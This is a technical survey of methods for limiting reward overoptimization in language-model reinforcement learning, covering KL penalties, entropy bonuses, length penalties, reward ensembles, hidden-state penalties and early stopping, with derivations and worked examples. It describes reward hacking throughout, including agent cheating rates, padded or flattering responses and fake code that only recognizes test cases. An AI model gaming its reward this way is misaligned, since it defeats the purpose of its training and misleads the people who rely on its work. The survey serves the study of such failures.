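# Are the regularizers against reward overoptimization one mechanism or several?

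## What overoptimization is and which six methods are meant to limit it

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is what the designers want but can rarely measure on millions of responses. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some familiar proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

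Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, because the model has started to exploit the proxy's errors. Earlier in a typical run, the two rewards rise together. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model improves at what the proxy measures even on new prompts, but the proxy isn't quite the right measure. Lambert's examples of overoptimization are long, confident-sounding responses that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because a quirk of the scoring favours them.

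Current models still game their tasks. In December 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of agent runs on ordinary tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

A regularizer is anything that developers add to training to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. Six kinds are in common use: KL penalties, entropy bonuses, length penalties, reward ensembles, hidden-state penalties and early stopping. Researchers who study one of them quite often conclude that it amounts to another. To judge such claims, we need to write out the methods and be careful about what "amounts to" means.

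### Where the reward comes from

The proxy reward can come from a learned reward model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a model that gives each response a score r. The model is fit so that the probability of a person preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between scores affects this probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. The set of comparisons is limited, and the model's scores for responses outside it are guesses.

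Where a task has checkable answers, a fixed rule can replace the reward model. In the training runs in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which are typical, a response earns 1 if its boxed answer matches the reference answer as a string, −1 if it does not match, and −2 if there is no boxed answer. Such a rule has no fitted parameters that could be wrong, but it checks only the boxed answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer earns full marks. A third option is a model judge, a second language model that grades each response against written instructions. It can grade open-ended work that string matching cannot, but it makes errors when a response misleads it.

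In *Lecture 10* of a course on the later stages of training, Lambert says that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned ones. Most of the theory and nearly all of the careful measurement concern learned reward models.

### The training objective

Two probability distributions appear in the standard objective. The policy, π, is the model in training, seen as a distribution over responses y to a prompt x. The reference model, π₀, is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, usually after supervised training on example responses. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

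KL(π, π₀) = E[log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)]

The average is over responses sampled from the policy, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π₀)

where β, the penalty strength, sets the price of each nat. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in the lecture:

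π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy makes the higher-reward response 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 1, and 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

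The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error, so the exponential factor is the product of exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β). Lowering β magnifies both in the same way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies rule-based rewards, notes that the penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change.

### How the true reward rises and falls

By 2022 researchers had often seen overoptimization but had seldom measured it, because each point on a curve of true reward requires many human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of these labels for validation and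 used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the policy's true reward.

They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the standard algorithm, with the KL penalty set to zero in nearly all runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

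A plot of true reward against KL divergence from the reference model is a true-reward curve. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the true reward set to zero at the start, Gao and colleagues fitted these two:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b take different values for each method and each proxy. In both formulas, a drives the rise in true reward and b drives the fall. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks where log d = a/b − 1 and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Past the zero point, the optimized model is worse than the one the developers started from, even if its proxy reward is higher.

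Gao and colleagues tie each coefficient to a kind of error. The coefficient *a* reflects noise in the proxy reward. Picking high-scoring responses also picks responses whose scores are too high by chance, so the true reward climbs more slowly than the proxy reward. Well-behaved noise cannot make the true reward fall, though. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, and *b* reflects this error. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparison data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy that has moved far enough will produce answers for which this is false. Larger proxies had smaller *b*, while in reinforcement learning *a* hardly changed with proxy size. This fits the idea that more capable reward models mostly become more robust far from their training data.

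The best-of-n formula has some predictive support, because the researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and the researchers say it probably fails there.

The set-up has two limitations that affect all the work built on it. First, the gold model is itself a model, so the experiment includes the proxy's errors about the gold model but not the gold model's errors about what people prefer. Second, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both while true reward was rising and while it was falling. When the researchers plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Comparisons at equal KL divergence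 are therefore reliable only when they use the same optimization algorithm.

### The six regularizers

The KL penalty changes the objective by adding the second term above, −β · KL(π, π₀). Code usually implements it by subtracting β(log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)) from each response's reward, which on average subtracts β times the KL divergence. The first project to train language models this way used a controller that raised β when the KL divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Developers later settled on a small constant β. Lambert says in the lecture that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the term.

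An entropy bonus also changes the objective, to E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π), where the entropy H(π) = −E[log π(y|x)] is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The optimal policy is exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x), which has the same form as before but without the reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, note that a model can increase its bonus by writing longer responses, since every extra token makes the whole response less probable. They divide the bonus by the length of the response to prevent this. Even so, the bonus did not reliably prevent overoptimization in their summarization runs with Pythia models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

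A length penalty changes the reward to counter one well-known error, the tendency of reward models to score long responses too high. Its simplest form is r(x, y) − λ|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. Current versions are more selective. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a recent language model, the penalty applies only to prompts on which a large enough share of the sampled responses succeed. Successful responses lose reward, up to a maximum deduction, if they exceed a set quantile of the successful lengths by more than a tolerated margin. In the runs of *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, the KL and entropy coefficients are both zero, and a penalty on overlong responses is the only one of these terms still in use.

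A reward ensemble changes the reward too. Developers train k reward models that differ, for example, in their random starting points, and combine their scores r₁ to r_k. The mildest rule takes the mean. Worst-case optimization takes the minimum, and uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. The last two rules lower a response's reward when its scores differ, on the theory that the scores are less reliable there.

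Hidden-state penalties change the reward according to what happens inside a network, and the two main designs look inside different networks. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, look at the policy. Their method, EPPO, adds up the absolute values of the activations entering the final layer, subtracts the same sum for the activations leaving it, and calls the result the energy loss, ΔE. They had noticed that ΔE creeps up during reinforcement learning and is especially high for responses that exploit the reward. The new reward is

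r(x, y) − η · |ΔE(π₀) − ΔE(π)|

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look inside the reward model, which they train to compress each response into a short vector s that keeps only what bears on human preference. Responses from the reference model form a cloud of such vectors, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Their penalty, IBL, is the distance from that cloud, scaled by the cloud's spread in each direction:

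r(x, y) − γ · √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

Early stopping changes only the length of training. The developers end the run at some step T and keep the policy they have. Ideally T is the step at which the true reward peaks, which on the fitted curve for reinforcement learning is where the KL divergence equals exp(2(a/b − 1)). Developers can't observe that peak outside a gold-model experiment, so they need a substitute, such as a fixed KL budget or an alarm. The alarm in the IBL work flags any response whose distance from the reference cloud would have a probability below some threshold, for example 1%, if the cloud were Gaussian. A rising share of flagged responses is a signal to stop.

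The distinction between changing the reward and changing the objective is not sharp. A length penalty of the form λ|y|, an ensemble and IBL all give a particular response the same score throughout training. The KL and entropy deductions depend on the policy's current probabilities, so the same response can incur no deduction early in training and a large one later. The length penalty in *MiMo-V2.6* is a change to the reward, but its standard comes from the successful responses that the current policy samples, so the same response can be penalized at one stage of training and not at another. EPPO is also presented as a change to the reward, but ΔE(π) depends on the policy's current weights, so the penalty on a given response drifts during training.

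### Four senses of "the same"

Several papers describe one of these methods as similar or equivalent to another. Gao and colleagues liken the effect of a KL penalty in their experiment to early stopping. In the EPPO paper, Miao and colleagues interpret their penalty as a kind of entropy regularization. In the IBL paper, Miao and colleagues prove that the IBL penalty is equivalent, within the reward model's compressed space, to pessimism, which means scoring a response below its estimated reward where the estimate is uncertain. The first claim is about the shape of a measured curve, and the other two are about the mathematics of an objective. Even if all three are true, they don't show that a developer can swap one method for another.

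Two methods have the *same optimum* if the same policy maximizes both objectives. One can often prove this, but it describes where training would end if it converged, which real runs seldom do. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy to keeping the reference and lowering β in steps. The two schedules would share an optimum at every stage if every stage converged, but replacing the reference worked better in the experiment.

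Two methods follow the *same training path* if they take the model through the same sequence of policies, even if they move at different speeds or end at different points. When this strict condition holds, a developer could replace either method with the other by choosing when to stop training.

Two regularizers give the *same true reward at the same KL* if their curves of true reward against KL coincide. Gold-model experiments measure these curves, so much of the evidence comes in this form. Regularizers that share a training path must also share a curve, but a shared curve does not imply a shared path, because the curve records only each policy's KL and true reward, and very different policies can match on both.

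Finally, two methods may *fail on the same responses*, meaning that the same responses earn a high proxy reward and a low true reward under both. This sense matters most to someone considering combining two methods, because the second adds little if both fail to prevent the same bad responses.

A small example shows how much the last two senses can differ. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, one helpful, one padded and one flattering, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The helpful response has a true reward of 1 and the others 0, but the proxy scores the padded and flattering ones highest. Training with one regularizer ends with probability 0.6 on the padded response and 0.2 on each of the others, while training with another ends with 0.6 on the flattering response and 0.2 on each of the others. Both policies are about 0.15 nats from the reference model,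 and in both the true reward has dropped from 0.33 to 0.2, so they are the same point on a true-reward curve. However, a length penalty would help only with the first.

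## The view that every method is a penalty for leaving a reference distribution

One attempt to unify the regularizers treats each of them as a version of the KL penalty. On this view, a regularizer consists of a reference distribution and a penalty for leaving it, and a length penalty and an entropy bonus look different only because they use different references. The claim concerns objectives and their optima, and most of it follows from a few lines of algebra, but it is less clear whether the algebra helps anyone choose a regularizer.

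### The optimum as a Bayesian update

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty has a short proof. Leave out the prompt x and write the objective as one average over the policy's responses:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) = −β · E[log π(y) − log π₀(y) − r(y)/β]

Let π* stand for the formula, π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Its logarithm is log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Substituting this into the average turns the objective into

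β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The term β · log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so π* is the only maximum. Maximizing the policy's penalized reward is therefore equivalent to minimizing its KL divergence from π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets π* as a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence in favour of response y. For example, if r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that y is inoffensive and β = 1, then π* is the reference model conditioned on writing something inoffensive. Sampling from the reference model and discarding each draft with probability equal to its chance of being offensive would give the same distribution.

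With β below 1, the policy updates too far. The factor exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, so training at β = 0.1 counts one judgment from the reward model as if ten independent judges had agreed on it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate how extreme the result is. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one of two responses that the reference model gives equally often. A well-fitted reward model gives the popular response a reward log 4 higher than the other, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy gives the popular response 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as often. Developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1.

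Korbak and colleagues worried mainly that a policy trained on reward alone ends up giving only its highest-scoring response, which they consider a defect even if the reward is perfect. In the comments on the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader objected that the best action is not random, that staying near the original distribution is something of a hack, and that developers who want diversity should put it into the reward. Another replied that people may never be able to give good feedback on some complex tasks, in which case staying close to existing data is an important protection against optimizing bad feedback. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can repair the proxy reward. If no one can, the reference model is valuable because it contains information that the proxy lacks.

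*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) bases a safety proposal on the Bayesian reading. Developers would keep a language model as a predictor of text and use KL-penalized training only to condition it. The paper recommends bounded rewards because they limit the update. If all scores lie within a range of width D, the odds between two responses can change by a factor of at most exp(D/β). The paper also warns that many rewards do not correspond to any clear condition. A model rewarded for images that people find beautiful might condition on the world being more beautiful, or on someone trying to please the rater.

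### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives a helpful response with probability 0.60, a bland one with probability 0.39 and an exploit, which fools the reward model, with probability 0.01. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 3, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The formula for π* then gives these optimal policies:

| Penalty strength | Helpful | Bland | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
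|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0 |
| β = 1.45 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 1.87 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 2.96 | −0.96 | 4.42 |

As β decreases, the true reward rises and then falls, as it does in gold-model experiments. At first the helpful response gains more probability from the bland one than the exploit gains from both. But the exploit's proxy reward is 2 higher than the helpful response's, so the odds of exploit to helpful are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(2/β), which is about 7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5. The exploit stays less likely than the helpful response only because the reference model's odds against it are 60 to 1, and the two become equally likely when β falls to about 0.49.

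### A penalty and a limit give the same policies

Some developers prefer to set a hard limit on the KL divergence and maximize reward within it. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that this is equivalent to penalizing the divergence, by strong duality, a standard result about convex problems. There is also a direct argument. Suppose the optimal policy for some penalty weight β has a KL divergence of ε. Any other policy within the limit ε has the same penalty or a smaller one. If it also had a higher reward, it would score better on the penalized objective than the optimal policy, which is impossible. So the optimal policy for β is also the best policy within the limit ε.

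As β falls from infinity to zero, the optimal policy's KL divergence rises continuously from zero to −log of the reference model's total probability for the highest-scoring responses. Every KL limit between these two values therefore corresponds to some β. In the example, the maximum is −log 0.01, or 4.6 nats, and a limit of 1.55 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.5. With many prompts, a single β corresponds to a limit on the average KL divergence across prompts, so the divergence may be far higher on some prompts than on others.

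These policies form a frontier, since each has the highest proxy reward available at its KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy reward along the frontier is exactly

β · [KL(π, π₀) + KL(π₀, π)]

If the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this simplifies to σ · √(2 · KL(π, π₀)). Korbak and colleagues had acknowledged that their account did not explain why measured proxy reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and this formula fills that gap. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n sampling came close to the frontier, but policies trained with three common algorithms fell well short of it.

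### The filter property

For any two responses y and y′, dividing the optimal policy's probabilities gives

π*(y) / π*(y′) = [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′)) / β)

When the two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, and the policy keeps the reference model's odds between them at every value of β. This filter property matters most for rule-based rewards, where all accepted responses earn the same score. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that training with such rewards changes how often the policy gives an accepted response, but not the mix of accepted responses. If a tenth of the accepted responses to a prompt were wrong before training, a tenth are still wrong at the optimum.

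Suppose that on a coding prompt, the reference model solves the problem 30% of the time, writes fake solutions that only recognize the test cases 10% of the time, and fails the tests otherwise. All passing code gets a reward of 1. At the optimum, a quarter of passing code is fake for every β. The overall rate of fake code ranges from 10% with a very strong penalty to 25% with a very weak one, so a KL penalty cannot remove an exploit that the reference model already produces. Learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but the same formula applies. An exploit becomes less likely relative to a good response only if the proxy scores the exploit lower.

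The property is useful when the checker is sound. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses the limit of small β as an explicit target for training on checkable tasks, because a reference model restricted to correct answers keeps every correct solution it had. But according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated when the penalty is weak and rewards are equal, so a narrow range of answers may be a result of the objective rather than a failure of training.

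The guarantee holds for each prompt separately. Li and colleagues found that when they pooled accepted responses across prompts, the share of wrong answers rose by 0.057 under pure filtering, only because prompts with more wrong answers came to supply more of the accepted responses. The guarantee also applies only to the optimum, and ordinary training, in which all prompts share the same parameters, departs from that optimum.

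### Folding a cost into the reference

Developers can change the odds between two equally rewarded responses by giving one of them a cost. Let c(y) be any cost that depends only on the prompt and the response. Subtracting it from the reward gives the optimal policy

π₀(y) · exp((r(y) − c(y)) / β) / Z

The exponential splits into exp(r(y)/β) and exp(−c(y)/β). Grouping the cost with the reference model gives a new reference distribution,

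π_c(y) = π₀(y) · exp(−c(y)/β) / Z_c

and the policy above is the KL optimum for the original reward with π_c as the reference. This rewriting is folding. It holds away from the optimum as well, because for every policy

E[r(y) − c(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_c) + β · log Z_c

The two objectives differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient everywhere. In this case at least, the two regularizers have the same training path as well as the same optimum.

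In the coding example, suppose a detector subtracts 0.5 from the reward of fake solutions, and β = 0.1. Folding this penalty into the reference model multiplies its probability for fake code by exp(−5), or about 0.007. The fake share of passing solutions drops from 25% to about 0.2%.

For a length penalty, c(y) = λ|y|, and the folded reference is π₀(y) · exp(−λ|y|/β), rescaled. Each token multiplies a response's probability by exp(−λ/β), as if the reference model's drafts faced a fixed risk of being discarded at every token. With λ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that risk is about 10% per token. If the reference model gives two responses equally often and one is 100 tokens longer, the folded reference makes the longer one about 22,000 times less likely than the shorter one.

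Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) use this optimum in practice in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, has no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for π* to give the reward, r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z, and then fits the policy directly to people's comparisons. A comparison depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. Park and colleagues add a length penalty before solving for the reward, which gives the usual DPO loss plus a term for the difference in length between the two responses. Ordinary DPO with the folded reference would have exactly the same loss. In their runs, the extra term brought response lengths much closer to the reference model's. They remark that the derivation works for a general regularizer.

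Folding the penalty into the reference distribution works for several methods in this survey. For an uncertainty-weighted ensemble, the resulting reference gives less probability to responses on which the members disagree. In the IBL penalty's reference, a response's probability falls exponentially with its distance from the cloud of reference responses.

But a cost can be folded into the reference distribution only if β is positive and the cost stays fixed. Without a KL or entropy term, there is no reference distribution to fold the cost into. The training runs in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* use neither term, so the identity doesn't apply to them. The penalties in EPPO and *MiMo-V2.6* change with the policy, so a folded reference for either would change during training. Even a fixed cost gives a different reference for each β, since halving β squares the factor exp(−c/β).

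Early stopping fits this view least well because it adds no penalty. Stopping at a chosen KL divergence keeps the policy within a KL limit, but the algebra doesn't guarantee that the stopped policy is the best one within that limit.

### An entropy bonus is a penalty for leaving the uniform distribution

The formula for an entropy bonus contains no reference model, yet the bonus is a KL penalty too. Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of N possible responses the probability 1/N. Then

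KL(π, u) = E[log π(y)] + log N = log N − H(π)

Adding α · H(π) to the reward is therefore the same as subtracting α · KL(π, u), apart from a constant. Language models have a maximum response length, so N is finite, although enormous.

For a general reference model, the identity has an extra term:

−KL(π, π₀) = H(π) + E[log π₀(y)]

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this view as an equivalence between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. This is misleading because the two are equivalent only when E[log π₀(y)] is the same for every policy, which requires a uniform reference distribution π₀. Otherwise, a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward for responses that are likely under the reference model.

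In the three-response example, the extra term provides all the protection against the exploit. With an entropy bonus of strength 1 and no reference model, the exploit no longer starts with odds of 60 to 1 against it. The optimal policy then produces the exploit with probability 0.84 and gets a true reward of −0.73, compared with 0.64 under a KL penalty of the same strength.

Some developers use an entropy bonus alongside a KL penalty. Collecting the terms gives the optimum

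π₀(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(r(y)/(α+β)) / Z

This is the optimum for a KL penalty of strength α + β to a flattened reference, made by raising every probability to a power below 1 and rescaling. Flattening shifts probability from common responses to rare ones. With α = β = 1, the example's reference goes from 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to 0.52, 0.42 and 0.07, which makes the exploit nearly seven times as likely under the reference. The true reward at the optimum is 0.35, well below the 0.64 from the KL penalty alone, even though the combined objective contains more regularization.

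The formula also equals the KL-only optimum raised to the power β/(α+β) and rescaled. Slocum and colleagues compare this to sampling whole responses at a higher temperature. In their chat experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, it restored diversity with less loss of quality than raising the temperature token by token. The entropy bonus helps against overoptimization once the exploit dominates, but does harm while the exploit is still rare. In the example, the exploit dominates at β = 0.25, and an equally strong entropy bonus raises the true reward from −0.96 to −0.74 by making all other responses more common.

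### Entropy bonuses in training

If an entropy bonus is a penalty for leaving the uniform distribution, it should protect a model only to the extent that the uniform distribution is a sensible reference. For language it is a poor one, because almost every string of random tokens is gibberish. Almost every string also has the maximum length, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the strings of maximum length outnumber all shorter ones together by about 50,000 to 1. An unmodified bonus therefore pulls the policy towards responses that are as long as possible, which explains why Çağatan and Akgün had to divide their bonus by response length.

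Their experiments come closest to a direct test. The KL-penalty and entropy-bonus runs used the same optimizer and added the term to the reward in the same way. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' summaries against reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, KL-penalized training was stable, but the entropy runs quickly overoptimized at all three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), whatever the strength of the bonus.

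Lower learning rates helped in some cases. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion model improved on its starting point, but it did about as well with the bonus set to zero. The 6.9-billion model was also stable at that rate. The 2.8-billion model overoptimized at every bonus strength, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, a twentieth of the rate at which its KL-penalized counterpart trained well.

Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to the entropy bonus's lack of a restoring force. As a policy drifts towards responses that are rare under the reference model, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. An entropy bonus gives more reward to responses that are less likely under the policy itself, however far the policy has drifted. It would be more exact to say that the bonus pulls the policy towards random text rather than towards the reference model. They also limited the size of each policy update much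 more tightly for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and it still overoptimized, which suggests that the problem was the objective rather than the step size.

However, dividing by length complicates this test of the theory. The modified bonus is neither the entropy of the policy's responses nor a KL penalty to any fixed distribution. Setting the derivative of the modified objective to zero gives a policy of the form exp(|y|(r(y) − m)/α), up to a constant factor, where m makes the probabilities add up to one. The effective penalty strength for a response is thus α/|y|, which is weaker for longer responses. The experiment shows that a practical entropy bonus is a poor substitute for a KL penalty, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a uniform reference.

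The theory does not explain another of their results. When they reversed the sign of the term, so that training penalized entropy, the 1-billion-parameter model stopped overoptimizing at a strength of 10⁻⁶. No strength they tried gave the 2.8-billion-parameter model a stable improvement. An objective that penalizes entropy has its optimum at a single response, which cannot explain why the penalty would prevent overoptimization. A likely reason is that the policy settled early on responses that were already common under the initial model and never reached the exploits.

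All of these runs used one random seed, one task and one family of fairly small models. The odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable could easily be chance. The contrast at 10⁻⁶ is harder to dismiss as chance, because it appeared at all three sizes and across the range of bonus strengths.

### The token-level bonus used for exploration

Much reinforcement-learning code contains an entropy bonus with a different purpose. It rewards the policy for keeping its next-token distribution spread out, so that the policy keeps trying new responses instead of settling too early on the first ones that work. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the token entropies add up to the entropy of the whole response, so in theory both bonuses reward the same quantity. But Çağatan and Akgün add their bonus to the reward for a complete response, while the exploration bonus usually goes straight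 into the training loss. There, its gradient flattens the distribution at each position, treating earlier tokens as fixed. Its coefficient also tends to be orders of magnitude smaller than the entropy weights that Slocum and colleagues use.

This bonus works well in robotics and games but does little for language models. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, found minimal gains from it in mathematical reasoning and traced the problem to the number of possible responses. Shen's bound on the reward that a policy can lose contains the term

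α · log(number of possible responses / number of best responses)

That equals the KL penalty to the uniform distribution for a policy that spreads itself evenly over the best responses. If a single response of 1,000 tokens is best and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the penalty is about 11,500 nats times α. In a small simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

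*TRE* (2026) describes the same problem token by token. The bonus moves a little probability to a vast number of invalid tokens, and one bad token can ruin a long chain of reasoning. If the chance of a bad token is 0.1% at each step, 63% of 1,000-token responses will contain at least one. *TRE* therefore encourages exploration only within a trusted region of tokens. Shen likewise computes entropy over the tokens that the policy already considers most probable, and reports consistent improvements over the baselines. Both remedies replace a reference distribution that is uniform over the vocabulary with one that is closer to uniform over plausible tokens.

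The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and describes their role in language-model training as unclear. Most of this work measures accuracy on problems with checkable answers, so it offers only indirect evidence on whether the bonus limits overoptimization.

### Is folding trivial?

A sceptic can object that folding is too general, because any cost, even a useless or harmful one, can be folded into a reference. For any policy π that gives some probability to every response the reference model π₀ can produce, the cost c(y) = r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) folds into a reference for which π is the KL optimum. Every such policy therefore maximizes reward minus a penalty for leaving some reference distribution, so that description rules out almost nothing.

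The objection is correct about the identity. In the earlier example with three responses, the true reward at β = 0.5 is 0.05. Adding a cost of 2 to the exploit raises the true reward to 0.89, while adding the same cost to the helpful response lowers it to −0.88. Both costs can be folded into the reference distribution equally well, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but the developer who penalized the exploit knew which response it was.

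A short calculation makes this more precise. Add a small multiple t of the cost c to a KL-penalized objective, and the true reward R at the optimum changes at the rate

−Cov(R(y), c(y)) / β

where the covariance is over the optimal policy's responses. A small cost helps exactly when it tends to fall on responses with low true reward, among the responses that the policy actually gives. Whether a length penalty or an ensemble's variance meets that condition depends on the reward model, the task and how far training has gone, and only an experiment can settle it.

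Folding still has some use because it puts penalties and reference probabilities on one scale, where β units of reward equal one nat of log-probability under the reference model. For example, suppose the reference model gives an exploit a thousandth of the probability of a good answer, and the exploit scores 2 higher. The exploit then needs an extra penalty once β falls below about 0.29. Lowering β strengthens both the reward's errors and any fixed penalty relative to the reference model.

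A cost can also help without identifying any bad responses. Suppose the cost is a fixed fraction of the proxy reward, c(y) = k · r(y), with k between 0 and 1. This cost adds no information to the proxy, and its only effect is to raise the penalty strength from β to β/(1 − k). In the example, setting k = 0.5 at β = 0.5 gives the same optimal policy as β = 1 without the cost. The true reward recovers from 0.05 to 0.64 because the policy optimizes the proxy less.

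## The view that every penalty only makes training stop sooner

A penalty equal to a fixed fraction of the proxy reward helps only because it makes the policy optimize the proxy less. Another unifying view is that all the regularizers work this way. Under this view, training moves the model along a single path, on which the true reward first rises and then falls, and a penalty only determines how far along the path the model gets. If this is right, a developer could replace any penalty by stopping training at the right time.

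### The KL-penalty experiment

The main evidence comes from the gold-model experiments of Gao and colleagues. In one set of runs, they varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The KL divergence kept growing throughout training with little or no penalty, but levelled off with a stronger one. However, the curves of true reward against KL divergence overlapped for the different penalties. A penalty made the true reward settle earlier but did not raise it at any given KL divergence, so they compared the penalty to early stopping.

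At the same KL divergence, penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones but no higher true reward. The penalty therefore widened the gap between the two rewards, and the researchers left it out of their other runs.

In a forum discussion of the results, a reader asked whether anyone had quantified the equivalence. One of the researchers replied that Gao and colleagues had only observed that the true-reward curves overlapped, and had no data to hand on how far a stopped model was from a penalized one. Another reader found the proxy curves shocking. Policies with different proxy rewards can't be the same, so the runs must have produced different policies that the gold model happened to score alike. This reader expected the equivalence to break down for a very good proxy, because such a proxy would nearly match the gold model, and a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence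 would then have to mean a higher true reward too. The reply was only a guess that heavily penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence and "those extra steps do something weird".

The paper warns that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. According to the forum reply, the overlap did not appear under some other settings, although it did appear again in other environments. The "unpenalized" baseline runs also had some KL control, because PPO discourages the policy from moving far from its own recent versions, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference model. The researchers did not know why this indirect control seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

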